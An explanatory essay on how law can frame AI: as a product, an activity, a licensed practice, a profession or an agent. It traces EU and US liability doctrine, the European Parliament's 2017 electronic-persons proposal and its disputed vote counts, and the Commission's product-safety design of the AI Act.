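# Why lawmakers framed AI as a product rather than an activity or a licensed agent

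## Five ways the law can treat an AI system

Any law on artificial intelligence (AI) has to put AI into a legal category, or framing, which determines who has duties, when those duties arise and what remedy follows when something goes wrong. Legislators and judges have mostly used existing categories, and five recur: AI as a product, an activity, a practice that needs a licence, the work of a professional, and an agent acting for someone else.

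Suppose that a hospital uses an AI system to set insulin doses, and one dose injures a patient. If the law treats the system as a product, the patient's lawyer asks whether it was unsafe when its maker put it on sale. An activity framing governs what people do with AI, such as developing or operating it, so the lawyer looks for a rule that the developer or the hospital broke. Licensing forbids an activity until an authority permits it, and the authority can later suspend or withdraw the permission. The questions are then whether anyone held a licence to run such a system and whether they should keep it. Professional liability, or malpractice, depends on whether professionals met their profession's standard of care. In this case, the professionals are the doctors who relied on the dose or, on a more ambitious view, the engineers who built the system. Under an agency framing, the system acts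 for the hospital as its principal, and the hospital is liable for the dose roughly as it would be for a nurse's mistake.

| Framing | Who has the duty | What triggers it | When control comes | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | The maker, and often the importer | Putting the product on the market | Safety checks before sale, liability after harm | Recall; compensation for harm from a defect |
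| Activity | Whoever develops or operates AI | Carrying on the activity | Mostly during the activity and after a breach | Orders and fines; sometimes compensation |
| Licence | The applicant, then the licence holder | Wanting to start the activity | Before it starts, then through supervision | Refusal, suspension or withdrawal of the licence |
| Profession | The practitioner | Taking on a client or patient | Mostly after harm | Compensation for malpractice; professional discipline |
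| Agency | The principal | An act by the agent within its authority or job | After the act | The principal honours the deal or pays for the harm |

The product row covers product safety law and product liability law. Product safety law applies before a product is sold. *The AI Act and Its Impact on Product Safety, Contracts and Liability* (De Graaf and Veldt, 2022) describes the proposal for the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, as aimed at the risks of placing an AI system on the EU market or putting it into service there. Product liability law makes the manufacturer pay after a product causes harm. A contributor to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, sees an advantage in its focus on defects in the product rather than on the developer's practices, which outsiders often cannot see.

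Not all lawmakers have chosen the product framing, and many laws mix framings. The EU explicitly treats AI as a product. Its AI Act follows the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common system for product safety law. The law firm Freshfields explains that the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive also counts software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The hospital in the example would still be liable for its own carelessness under national fault rules, which differ from country to country, as Petruta Pirvan points out in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. American courts often refuse to classify software as a product. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), they reason that it supplies only information and ideas, and they send claimants to negligence law instead. Some critics would drop the product framing altogether.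 In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht argues that policy should focus on the companies that build AI and on who controls data, computing power and models.

### Strict liability, negligence and vicarious liability

Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness. The standard example is a bottle of Coca-Cola that exploded in a Californian waitress's hand. *Commentary on Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co. of Fresno* (Chamallas and Finley, 2020) notes that lawyers often trace strict product liability to Justice Roger Traynor's separate opinion in that case, which would have made the bottler pay without proof of fault. The idea became California law in 1963, in a case about a home power tool that threw a piece of wood at its user's forehead. CALI's open textbook chapter *Strict Products Liability* describes the facts of that case.

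The EU's first product liability law, the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985), makes producers strictly liable, but the injured person must still prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety "which a person is entitled to expect". The producer also has defences, for example that the defect probably arose only after the product went into circulation, or that nobody could have discovered it with the scientific knowledge of the time.

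Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) breaks the UK version into a duty of care, a breach of it, harm and loss. All of these mattered in the Supreme Court of California's *Gagne v. Bertran* (1954). The buyers of two building lots paid a man $10 an hour to drill test holes and check for fill, the added earth that can force a builder to dig deeper foundations. He reported none below 16 inches. In places the fill was actually three to six feet deep, and the foundations cost $3,093.65 more than planned. One of his employees had noticed fill four to five feet down, so the court held that he had not used the ordinary skill of his trade.

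But the court would not hold him liable merely for being wrong, because he had never guaranteed his results and people who hire experts "purchase service, not insurance". It also set aside the buyers' award because they had not shown that the land was worth less than they had paid. Traynor, the judge who had wanted the bottler to pay regardless of fault, wrote the opinion.

Vicarious liability makes one person answer for another's wrong because of the relationship between them. If a courier firm's driver knocks down a cyclist while on a delivery round, the firm pays, however carefully it chose and trained the driver. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the test of employment as control over how the work is done, not only over its result. Agency law has a similar rule for contracts. An agent's acts bind the principal if the principal authorised them or led outsiders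 to believe it had. For example, a shop manager who orders stock commits the shop to pay for it.

### Why liability law separated products from services

The reasoning behind Traynor's two positions is clearest in *La Rossa v. Scientific Design Company, Inc* (1968), from the Third Circuit, an American federal appeals court. An engineering firm had designed a chemical plant and was supervising its start-up. A worker who loaded dusty, vanadium-coated pellets into a reactor there developed throat cancer and died. A jury rejected his estate's negligence claim, and on appeal the estate argued that the firm should be liable without fault.

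The court refused, explaining that strict liability developed because mass producers sell to many distant consumers, who cannot inspect the goods or trace a defect back through the distribution chain to someone's carelessness. The engineers, by contrast, had served one industrial client, and their work affected a small group of its employees. The court also cited an earlier New Jersey case in which a child injured by a defective heating system could recover from a builder of mass-produced homes. The judges in that case saw no rational distinction between such a builder and any other mass manufacturer.

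European law drew a similar line, and its courts still apply it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) concerned an Austrian newspaper that had advised readers with rheumatism to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. One reader left it on for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service and the newspaper was merely its medium. Using a defective physical product can also count as providing a service. 2TG's *Is advice in a newspaper a product?* (2021), a case note from a London barristers' chambers, describes an earlier case in which a boy was burned by a faulty heated mattress during surgery. The hospital had bought the mattress from a supplier, so under the directive it was only a service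 provider.

In the horseradish case the court added that liability for services belongs in separate legislation. The European Commission had proposed such a law in 1990, as Papathanasiou (2011) recounts in *The Law and Policy of Regulating the European Internal Market*. The proposal kept fault as the basis of liability but shifted the burden of proof, so the supplier would have to show that it had taken care. The trade magazine Commercial Motor warned that this could cause "untold problems" for the manager of a repair workshop. Service professionals strongly opposed the plan, the EU's advisory Economic and Social Committee rejected it by 67 votes to 62, and the Commission withdrew it in 1994. Politics, as well as principle, therefore partly explains why liability differs between products and services.

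### Is making AI a skilled service?

Lawyers disagreed about whether software is a product or a service long before the current laws. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) reports that Gerstner leaned towards calling software a product, partly because a court had accepted electricity as one, while Cole thought product law was "partially applicable at best" to AI and preferred to call AI a service.

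Prifti makes the fullest case for treating AI as a service in *Is Artificial Intelligence a product or a service?*, written when the AI Act was still a proposal. When craftsmen made things by hand, the result depended on the individual maker. Mass production made results uniform, so the law could judge a manufacturer by the result alone. Services still depend on personal skill, which is why patients seek second opinions from doctors, so the law judges a service by the care that went into it. Building, evaluating and testing an AI model also take skills that the industry has not fully standardised, and two competent teams may go about them differently. Prifti concludes that making AI is closer to providing a service than to manufacturing, though he expects this to shift as the work becomes more routine.

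This account is only partly right as history. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive relating to the approximation of the laws* (1976), in which the Commission first proposed strict product liability, relied on two other reasons. Injured people faced "almost insurmountable difficulties of proof" against large manufacturers, and a producer could spread the cost of accidents over all its customers through the price. The Commission wanted to cover craft products as well, though it conceded that a craftsman's constant supervision probably meant fewer defects. The preamble of the 1985 law limits strict liability to goods that are "industrially produced", which supports Prifti, but the definition of a product in Article 2 has no such limit. If difficulty of proof and cost-spreading are the real grounds for strict liability, they apply fully to AI. A patient, for example, has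 little hope of finding the careless step in a training process at a company they never dealt with.

The skill that goes into an AI system also does not settle whether it is a service. Car makers employ designers whose judgment differs from firm to firm, and a car is still a product. Mass production standardised the copying of designs, and software copies perfectly. Every copy of a model therefore shares the same flaw, which makes it a design flaw. For such flaws, the contrast between judging results and judging care is weaker, even within product law. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) groups American design-defect law with negligence, as rules that work poorly where nobody can identify a fault, and reserves the phrase "truly strict" for the kind of liability that applies to manufacturing defects.

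Prifti's argument is stronger at the other end, where people put a system to use, because identical copies can give different results. Pirvan, in the IAPP article, observes that performance also depends on the input data, the setting, and the competence of those who deploy and test the system, and calls for a hybrid that covers both product defects and professional negligence. That seems to fit the evidence better. A system that consultants build for one hospital resembles the engineers' chemical plant, while a chatbot with millions of users resembles the mass-produced houses. The horseradish case still makes chatbots difficult to classify, since a chatbot can give the same wrong advice as a newspaper. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* treats "mere information" as a special case and examines three ways chatbots might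 come under the new directive.

### Goals, learning and action without a human decision

Three features of AI make it hard to fit into any of these categories. A system pursues a goal when its user specifies an end and the system works out the means. It learns after release when new data or updates change its behaviour. It acts without a human decision at each step when nobody approves its individual actions. A system can have one feature without the others. For example, a car's emergency brake acts without anyone's approval but does not plan, and a route planner works out the route but leaves the driving to a person. An AI agent takes many steps towards a goal with limited human oversight, so it has the first and third features, and it may also learn after release.

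Unsupervised action causes the most difficulty for negligence, because people are liable only for harm that they could reasonably have foreseen. In an example from *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a user who tells an agent to send an email can foresee that it will open the application, write the text and press send. But an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt, and many of them will surprise the user. This obstacle may shrink with time, because a type of failure becomes foreseeable once users commonly know that agents are prone to it. *Operational Agency* adds that autonomy also makes it hard to identify what reasonable care would have been.

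Framings that judge an AI system at a single moment are a poor fit for systems that keep learning after release. Under the 1985 directive, courts judge a product's safety partly by when it went into circulation, and the producer can escape liability for a defect that arose later. That could include a defect the system developed through what it learned in use. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the 2024 directive closes this gap by making the producer strictly liable for such defects too. Licensing has a related weakness, since the authority examines a system as it stood on a certain day. Duties attached to an activity suit a changing system better because they last as long as the activity does.

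Agency law presupposes an agent who can owe duties, which makes it hard to apply to an AI system, even one that pursues goals on someone's behalf. A human agent owes the principal loyalty and care, and the principal can sue for a breach. An AI agent cannot owe duties, so the law has to place them on someone else, such as the deployer, the person or firm that uses the system under its own authority. A proposal to make robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause, would instead have put liability on the machine. Vicarious liability is also hard to apply because it rests on control, and the more freely a system acts, the harder it is to show who controlled it.

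*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes applying ordinary product law when a person uses AI purely as a tool. When harm arose because a person and an AI system shared authority over a sustained period, courts would reconstruct the plans of both and ask who had control, as they do for principals and agents. This approach requires a usable record of the interactions between the person and the system, and the paper concedes that without one, strict liability serves the victim better.

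## The 2017 proposal for electronic persons and licensed robot designers

The idea that a robot might itself owe compensation entered EU politics through the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, which set up a working group on robotics in January 2015. Mady Delvaux, a social democrat from Luxembourg, wrote the committee's draft report, *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), in which she called it "more and more urgent" to settle whether robots should have their own legal status.

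On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a milder version, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*. Parliament cannot propose EU laws, so it used the resolution to ask the European Commission to propose a directive. The Commission could refuse if it gave its reasons, as EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence* noted at the time.

### Why Parliament expected the existing rules to fail

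Parliament made its case for new liability law in recitals Z to AI, part of the lettered statements of reasons that open the resolution. Robots had begun to learn from experience and take "quasi-independent decisions", which made them more like agents that act on their surroundings. Parliament defined autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out in the world without outside control, a purely technological property that varied with a robot's design. It argued that the more autonomous a robot is in this sense, the harder it is to call it a simple tool of its manufacturer, operator, owner or user.

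Under the law in force, a robot could not be liable. A human could be liable if the harm could be traced to someone who could have foreseen and avoided it. If a care robot worked out its own way of lifting patients and dropped one, perhaps nobody could have foreseen that movement, and the patient would have no careless person to sue. Parliament concluded that the traditional rules would not identify who had to pay in such cases. It saw the same gap in contract law, where machines could choose their counterparties, negotiate terms and decide whether to perform.

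Parliament considered product liability inadequate for robots. According to recital AH, the 1985 directive covered only manufacturing defects and left the burden of proof on the injured person. Parliament also expected robots that learned from their own varied experience to behave in ways nobody could predict.

This argument works well against negligence but less well against strict liability. Parliament conceded in recital AD that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does, whether or not anyone foresaw the harm. The claim about manufacturing defects was also wrong, because the directive's test of expected safety covers bad designs and missing warnings too. A narrower complaint remains about the difficulty of proof and the producer's defence for defects that arise after release.

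Parliament also conflated the problem of a victim who cannot find out which of five companies should pay with that of a victim harmed without anyone being careless. A register, or a rule that sets in advance who pays, can solve the first problem without any theory of machine autonomy.

The resolution covered less than its language about "bots" and AI suggests. A "smart robot" had to adapt its behaviour to its environment and have "at least a minor physical support", while learning was optional. A chatbot, or a software agent that books and pays for flights, would have had trouble meeting that definition because it has no body of its own, even though the recital on contracts describes such software.

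### What changed between the draft and the adopted text

Delvaux's draft went considerably further than the resolution that Parliament passed.

| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Adopted text, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of new liability rules | Settle how a machine can be partly or wholly responsible | Clarify the liability of the various people and firms involved |
| Strict liability | The general rule | One of two approaches for the Commission to assess |
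| Greater autonomy | Lowers the responsibility of other parties | Raises the responsibility of the robot's trainer |
| Compensation fund | Could also hold investments, gifts and payments for the robot's services | No mention of these uses |
| Electronic persons | Have "specific rights and obligations" | Make good any damage, "in the long run"; no mention of rights |

The most important change concerned autonomy. Under Delvaux's draft, a company could have reduced its own responsibility by building a robot that needed less supervision. Paragraph 56 of the adopted text removes that incentive by making the trainer's responsibility increase with the robot's autonomy or capacity to learn, and with the length of its training. But Parliament did not say who the trainer is, which could be the manufacturer that trained the robot before sale or the hospital that taught it a ward's routine. Parliament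 also warned against confusing skills that come from training with skills a robot acquires by itself, but gave no rule for the second kind. It did insist that a human must be responsible "at least at the present stage".

The alternative to strict liability was a "risk management approach", which would hold liable whoever could minimise the risk and deal with its consequences, whether or not they had been negligent.

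Paragraphs 57 to 59 then cover insurance and compensation funds. The model was compulsory car insurance, but that covers drivers' mistakes, whereas robot insurance would have to take account of everyone in the chain, from programmer to owner. A fund would pay where no insurance existed. Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into a fund, or jointly took out insurance, might get limited liability in return. Parliament did not decide whether to have one fund for all robots or one for each category, or whether contributors should pay once, when the robot went on the market, or throughout its life.

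Each robot would have a registration number that linked it to its fund. If a delivery robot smashed a shop window, the shopkeeper could look up the number in an EU register to find out who had contributed to the fund and the limit of the fund's liability for property damage. Under paragraph 52, compensation for other harm could not be restricted merely because the cause was not human.

The last item in this list, paragraph 59(f), suggests a legal status of electronic person for "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots", which would make them responsible for the damage they cause. The status might also apply to robots that deal independently with third parties. Parliament asked the Commission only to "explore, analyse and consider" this idea, among other options, in an impact assessment. The annex, which sets out what the requested directive should contain, includes registration,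 compulsory insurance and a fund, but not electronic persons.

### The model licences

The annex also contains a Charter on Robotics, with a code of conduct for engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and two documents called licences. The licence for designers has thirteen entries. Designers should build in privacy and "kill switches", make a robot's decisions traceable, and ensure that people can recognise it as a robot. They should also consider how the robot or the people around it might fail. The licence for users has eight entries. Users may expect a robot to perform the tasks its makers designed it for, but they may not collect personal information without explicit consent or turn a robot into a weapon.

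Both licences resembled the terms of use that come with software and were not licences in the usual legal sense. The European Parliament named no authority to issue the designers' licence and set no test for obtaining it or penalty for working without it. Unlike the code of conduct, the licences are not expressly voluntary, and some of their wording is strict ("you are not permitted"). But Parliament described them as models and asked only that the Commission take the charter's principles into account when it proposed laws.

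One provision does resemble licensing. Under it, designers should obtain a positive opinion from a research ethics committee before they test a robot in a real environment or involve humans in its development. The committee should consider withdrawing approval if researchers conduct a study unethically, and the research should then stop. But this requirement would have applied to research and testing, not to a finished robot on sale.

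The charter fits badly with paragraph 59(f) in another respect. Its code of conduct treats "humans, not robots, as the responsible agents".

Elsewhere the resolution treats robots as ordinary goods, so the product framing was already there in 2017, alongside the more famous proposal. Parliament wanted robots to need testing, certification and market approval in only one member state, followed by market surveillance, which is how EU product law works. A draft opinion from one of the committees that advised on the report also put robots under product safety and consumer protection rules. Parltrack, a site that republishes parliamentary records, reproduces the draft opinion with its amendments.

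### Which vote was which

Three sources report different vote counts for the resolution. The European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, a summary of the file, gives 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions. EU Reporter gives 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions. *Delvaux report adopted the European Parliament enters into transhumanist fiction* (2017), from the French bioethics news site Gènéthique, gives 313 to 285, with 20 abstentions.

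The official minutes, available in Polish as the European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), list all the votes and settle the matter:

- The resolution as a whole passed by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions.
- The vote of 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions, decided whether to keep a single word, "strictly", in recital AD, where Parliament accepted that manufacturers and others could be strictly liable for a robot's acts. The liberal group had asked for a separate vote on it.
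- An amendment to delete paragraph 59(f) failed, with 285 in favour, 313 against and 20 abstentions. Gènéthique reversed these numbers and reported them as the final result.

The mistake in Parliament's summary is probably a copying error, since the vote on "strictly" appears two rows above the final vote in the minutes. It makes the resolution seem to have passed more comfortably than it did. A request for legislation needs a majority of all members, which was 376 of 751 at the time, so the resolution passed with 20 votes to spare.

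The vote on deleting electronic persons split several political groups. According to Parltrack, German members of the centre-right group favoured deletion by 16 to 12, while their Polish colleagues opposed it by 20 to 1. Italian social democrats favoured deletion by 17 to 4, while all 20 British social democrats who voted opposed it.

The committee's final version, *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2017), raised the possibility of a tax on robots' work, which the full Parliament rejected by 302 votes to 288. Parliament kept paragraph 59(f) but struck out a way for consumers to claim compensation collectively from manufacturers of faulty intelligent machines, which would have been a more practical help to victims than a new kind of person.

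### The case against electronic persons

Before the vote, the Legal Affairs Committee had commissioned a study, *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (2016), in which the French legal scholar Nathalie Nevejans examined Delvaux's draft. She advised the committee to disregard legal personality for robots as both unhelpful and inappropriate. She argued that a robot has no consciousness or will of its own and cannot take part in legal life without a human behind it. She also feared that treating machines as persons would blur the line between them and people.

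Europe for Family, a campaign group that Gènéthique quoted the day after the vote, also warned of "confusion between man and machine" and predicted that manufacturers, designers, owners and users would all escape responsibility.

In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics, including Nevejans, sent the Commission an open letter opposing paragraph 59(f). They accused Parliament of overestimating what robots could do and basing its view of them on science fiction and sensational news. They considered three models for a robot's legal status. Under the natural person model, a robot would hold human rights such as dignity and citizenship. The company model would require people to represent and direct the robot. A trust, in which someone manages property for another's benefit, would also require a human trustee and would leave the question of liability open.

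Supporters of the proposal relied mainly on a comparison with companies, as Janosch Delcker reported for Politico in *Europe divided over robot "personhood"* (2018). As a legal person, a company can own property, make contracts and pay damages, though it has no mind and cannot marry. Delvaux told Delcker that she was unsure whether legal personality was a good idea, but was increasingly convinced that existing law was not enough and wanted all the options considered.

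The comparison answers the worry about moral status fairly well. Legal personality is a set of powers and duties, and lawmakers can grant a few of them without implying that the holder has feelings or dignity. But Delvaux's draft had encouraged the confusion by referring to a robot's rights and to financial operations "in the interests of the robot", and by leaving open that robots might one day become self-aware. The adopted text contains none of this.

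It is less clear whether a legal person needs humans behind it. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015) that American law may already allow a company without any human members. A founder would set up a limited liability company, bind it by agreement to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw. If Bayern is right, companies can exist without human control, though they usually have it.

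The more serious difficulty is that a robot owns nothing unless someone gives it assets, so a judgment against it may be worthless. People have used companies with few assets to limit their liability in the same way. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian hit by a taxi sued an owner who had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court held that this arrangement alone did not make the owner personally liable. If robots were electronic persons, a manufacturer could likewise give each one few assets, and would have less reason to make them safe.

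The Commission's expert group on liability and new technologies made the strongest argument against the proposal. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019) considers a driverless car that is liable for its own accidents. Someone would have to pay the car's insurance premiums or supply it with assets. If the money fell short, victims would seek compensation from whoever benefited from the car, and if there was always enough to match existing compensation, the car's legal personality would be a formality. The group concluded that harm from even fully autonomous systems generally comes from risks attributable to existing people or companies, and that where it does not, imposing new duties on them would be better than creating a new kind of person.

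A defender can reply that electronic personhood may be useful even as a formality, because a victim could sue the robot and leave the companies behind it to argue later over who bears the cost. This would address the real problem in recital AF, finding the right person to pay. But the law can achieve the same thing by making one existing party liable and requiring that party to insure. The expert group recommended strict liability for operators of technology that can cause significant harm in public spaces. It also wanted a firm that uses an autonomous system in place of a human helper to be liable for the system as it would be for the helper. This borrows from agency law without making the machine a person.

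Parliament had changed its position by 20 October 2020, when it passed a resolution on a civil liability regime for AI by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. In the resolution, drafted by the German Christian Democrat Axel Voss, Parliament held that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them.

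The 2020 resolution included a full draft regulation. Operators of high-risk AI systems would be strictly liable and would have to carry insurance. An operator was anyone who had a degree of control over the risk and benefited from the system's operation, so the definition could cover a company that supplied data and support from a distance as well as the firm using the system. Operators could avoid liability only by proving force majeure, not by showing that they had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. Operators of other AI systems would be liable unless they proved they were not at fault.

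Parliament's 2020 model treated AI more like an activity than a product or a person, because liability followed from running a risky system. This solved the problem of a robot having no money to compensate victims, but the model would have capped an operator's strict liability at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and certain serious non-physical harm. In 2017 Parliament had opposed restricting compensation for injury just because a machine caused it. The Commission did not adopt the 2020 model either, and in 2022 it proposed changes to product liability and fault rules instead.

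## How the European Commission chose product safety for the AI Act

The AI Act is the clearest example of the product framing, and the European Commission published its reasoning in unusual detail. It set out its first ideas in a White Paper in February 2020, then released the draft law in April 2021 with an impact assessment, which compared policy options and estimated their costs. The Commission gave several arguments for building the law on product safety, but it never weighed product safety against licensing, professional liability or agency law. The options it compared were mostly variations on an approach it had already sketched in the White Paper.

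### The White Paper's starting point

At first the Commission's "working assumption" was that new rules would cover both products and services that rely on AI. But most of the gaps it found in existing law were in product safety law. It was unclear whether that law covered software sold on its own, except in fields with explicit rules, such as medical devices. The law did not cover services, so AI health and financial services generally fell outside it. It dealt mainly with risks present when a product went on sale, although updates and machine learning could create new ones later. Responsibility also became unclear if someone other than the producer added AI to a product after the sale.

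One of the Commission's examples was a child's smartwatch with poor security. A stranger could use the watch to reach the child, but inspectors might find it hard to intervene because the danger did not come from the watch itself.

The Commission also took its proposed remedy from product law. High-risk AI would need an "objective, prior conformity assessment", a check before sale that could include testing, inspection or certification. The AI requirements would be added to existing checks for products that already had them, and the Commission wanted to create similar checks where none existed. Creating new checks mattered most for the later law because it extended product safety methods to things that no product law had covered, such as software that ranks job applicants.

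The Commission changed how it decided which systems were high-risk. In the White Paper, both the sector and the use had to be risky, so a hospital's appointment scheduler would not qualify even though healthcare is a risky sector. Recruitment and remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, would always qualify. By the time of the Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), officials had dropped the sector test because knowing the sector helped little in judging particular applications. Document management, for example, is harmless even in a court. They drew up a list of specific uses, starting from 132 that an international standards body had collected.

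### The New Legislative Framework, step by step

EU product laws once contained all the technical details, and those for cars and aircraft still largely do. In 1985 the EU adopted a "New Approach", under which legislators set only general requirements and leave the details to technical standards. The New Legislative Framework of 2008 added common rules on conformity assessment, the bodies that carry it out, and checks on products already on sale. The European Commission says more than 20 sectors now follow this model, including toys, medical devices and radio equipment.

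For a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, the proposed AI Act would work as follows:

1. The law sets essential requirements. For high-risk AI these concern the quality of the data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and security. The law does not say how accurate the software must be or which statistical test for bias the company should use.
2. European standards organisations fill in the details at the Commission's request. Standards are voluntary, but a company that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity": authorities assume that its product meets the requirements the standard covers. A company can also prove compliance in another way.
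3. The company carries out a conformity assessment. For recruitment software it does this itself, through documented internal checks, and no outside body has to approve the result.
4. It puts the CE mark on the product, which declares that the product meets EU requirements and can be sold throughout the EU. It also enters the software in a public EU database.
5. After the sale, national market surveillance authorities can inspect the software, demand documents and source code, order the company to fix or withdraw it, and impose fines. The company must monitor how the software performs and report serious incidents.

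The third step differs for other systems. If AI is a safety component of a lift or a medical device, the assessment is part of the existing procedure for that product, which usually involves an outside body. Remote biometric identification also needs an outside assessment, although the Commission would have allowed internal checks if the provider followed harmonised standards. Any substantial modification requires a new assessment.

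The procedure depends on the AI system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Laying Down Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), the draft law with its explanatory memorandum, classifies systems by that purpose, "in line with existing product safety legislation". The same text-analysis program could be high-risk if a company sells it to rank job applicants but almost unregulated if the company sells it to sort holiday photographs by caption.

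### What the Commission compared

The impact assessment sets out five options, which differ mainly in how much AI they cover and whether the rules are binding.

| Option | AI covered | Binding? | Check beforehand | Commission's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary label | Any system whose provider joins | Only for those who join | Self-assessment and a check by an authority | Uncertain take-up, little legal certainty |
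| Separate laws by sector | Uses that each law picks out | Yes | Depends on the sector | Slow, with a risk of conflicting rules |
| One law based on risk | Mainly high-risk uses | Yes | Conformity assessment | Effective and affordable |
| The same law with codes of conduct | High-risk uses, with voluntary codes for the rest | Yes for high-risk AI | Conformity assessment; self-assessment under the codes | Preferred |
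| One law for all AI | Every system | Yes | Conformity assessment | Much higher cost for little extra trust |

Cost was a large part of the case for limiting the law to high-risk AI. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) estimates that such systems would make up 5 to 15 per cent of all AI applications. Compliance would cost €100 million to €500 million in total by 2025, excluding verification. For an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, the supplier would pay €6,000 to €7,000 to comply and perhaps €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Industry and public authorities favoured limiting the binding rules to high-risk systems, while citizens and civil society groups were more likely to object.

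The European Commission then considered three ways to enforce the preferred law. The first had authorities act only after a system was on the market, using inspections, recalls and fines. The second relied on conformity assessment before that point. The third combined the two, and the Commission chose it as the most effective. In the public consultation on the White Paper, 62 per cent of respondents had supported a combination, and 3 per cent had wanted only checks after sale.

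The Commission let companies check most stand-alone software themselves because the regulation was new, the industry was changing quickly, and auditors were only starting to gain the necessary expertise. These reasons would have counted even more strongly against licensing, because an authority that cannot yet audit a recruitment program is hardly ready to decide which companies may build one.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews impact assessments inside the Commission, rejected the first version of the AI Act's assessment in December 2020. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) contains both of the Board's verdicts. In the first, the Board complained that the set of options was incomplete and focused on legal form, and that officials had not explained why they discarded some alternatives. It also asked how the new law would relate to the planned liability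 rules, and whether high compliance costs should change the balance between the two.

Officials resubmitted the document in February 2021, and the Board approved it in March, though it still found the cost figures poorly justified. The Board had asked for more options on prohibited practices, high-risk systems and obligations, but had not asked whether AI should count as a product. The final version has a table of discarded alternatives, nearly all of which concern details such as which practices to ban or which systems to register.

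### What the options left out

None of the five options required a developer to hold a licence. The closest requirement was prior authorisation for remote biometric identification in public places. Where the law allowed such use, the European Commission's plan would require a public authority to first submit a data protection impact assessment to the data protection authority, which could object within a fixed period. The plan also strictly limited where and when the system could run and whose faces it could search for. Only the authority using the system would need authorisation, not the company that built it.

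Two other features slightly resembled licensing. An authority could suspend the voluntary label if a provider broke its commitments, but the provider could presumably keep selling the system without it. Some products needed a certificate from an outside assessor before they could be sold, but the certificate covered the system, not the competence of the company behind it.

No option the Commission considered gave an AI system a legal role, either as a person or as somebody's agent. The Commission cited Parliament's 2017 resolution, which had suggested electronic personhood, but used it to support basing an AI law on the EU's power over the internal market. The Commission left liability for separate legislation, so the impact assessment did not examine whether stricter liability could replace some of the checks before sale.

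The Commission came closest to a different framing in an alternative that would have regulated a large part of AI as an activity. It discarded this alternative in one paragraph. Conformity assessment would have applied only to AI that posed a risk to safety. For AI that threatened fundamental rights, such as recruitment or credit-scoring software, providers would have had to supply documents and information, and the organisations using it would have had more extensive duties to manage the risks.

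The Commission gave two reasons for placing duties mainly on providers rather than users. Many problems arise in a system's design, which the provider controls. Organisations that use AI also already have to obey data protection and discrimination laws, which did not cover providers. These are good reasons to give providers duties but weaker reasons not to give users more duties too, and the Commission did not discuss a law that regulated both equally.

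### Article 114 and the other reasons on record

The EU has only the powers its treaties give it. For the AI Act, the Commission relied mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws so that the internal market works properly. A law based on Article 114 must genuinely help to remove obstacles to trade or distortions of competition, so the Commission needed evidence that national AI rules were starting to diverge. It cited Malta's voluntary certification for AI, Denmark's trial of a data ethics seal, and a German commission's call for a five-level risk system. If each country set its own requirements, a company might have to redesign its software for every market.

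In *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, Kaminski and Selbst write that the EU has used its power over its internal market to legislate on more and more subjects, much as the US federal government has used its power over interstate commerce. The Act's product safety rules are an example, even though concern for fundamental rights was one of the main motives behind them.

Article 114 made product safety the easy choice for the AI Act, because the EU had passed product laws under its internal market powers for decades and the courts were familiar with them. But the article did not require the Commission to treat AI as a product, and the Commission did not claim that it did. Article 114 covers services as well as goods. In September 2020, seven months before it proposed the AI Act, the Commission used the same article as the basis for a law that requires companies to obtain authorisation before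 they offer crypto-asset services. Licensing AI developers would have raised other objections, but Article 114 did not rule it out.

The European Commission needed a second legal basis for the proposal's limits on real-time biometric identification by the police, because those limits had nothing to do with the internal market. It relied on Article 16 of the same treaty, which concerns data protection. These limits were the rules closest to a licence, and they fitted least well into a market law.

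The other reasons on record are more practical:

- Existing authorities could do much of the work. Inspectors and assessment bodies already dealt with machinery, toys and medical devices, and the Commission thought each country would need between 1 and 25 additional full-time staff. For AI used by banks, it wanted the existing financial supervisors to take charge.
- Standards are easier to update than legislation. The law could state the desired outcome and leave the technical solution to documents that experts revise regularly.
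- Companies would know where they stood. A fixed list of high-risk uses would tell a provider whether the law applied, whereas a general test would leave each provider to work out the answer at its own risk.

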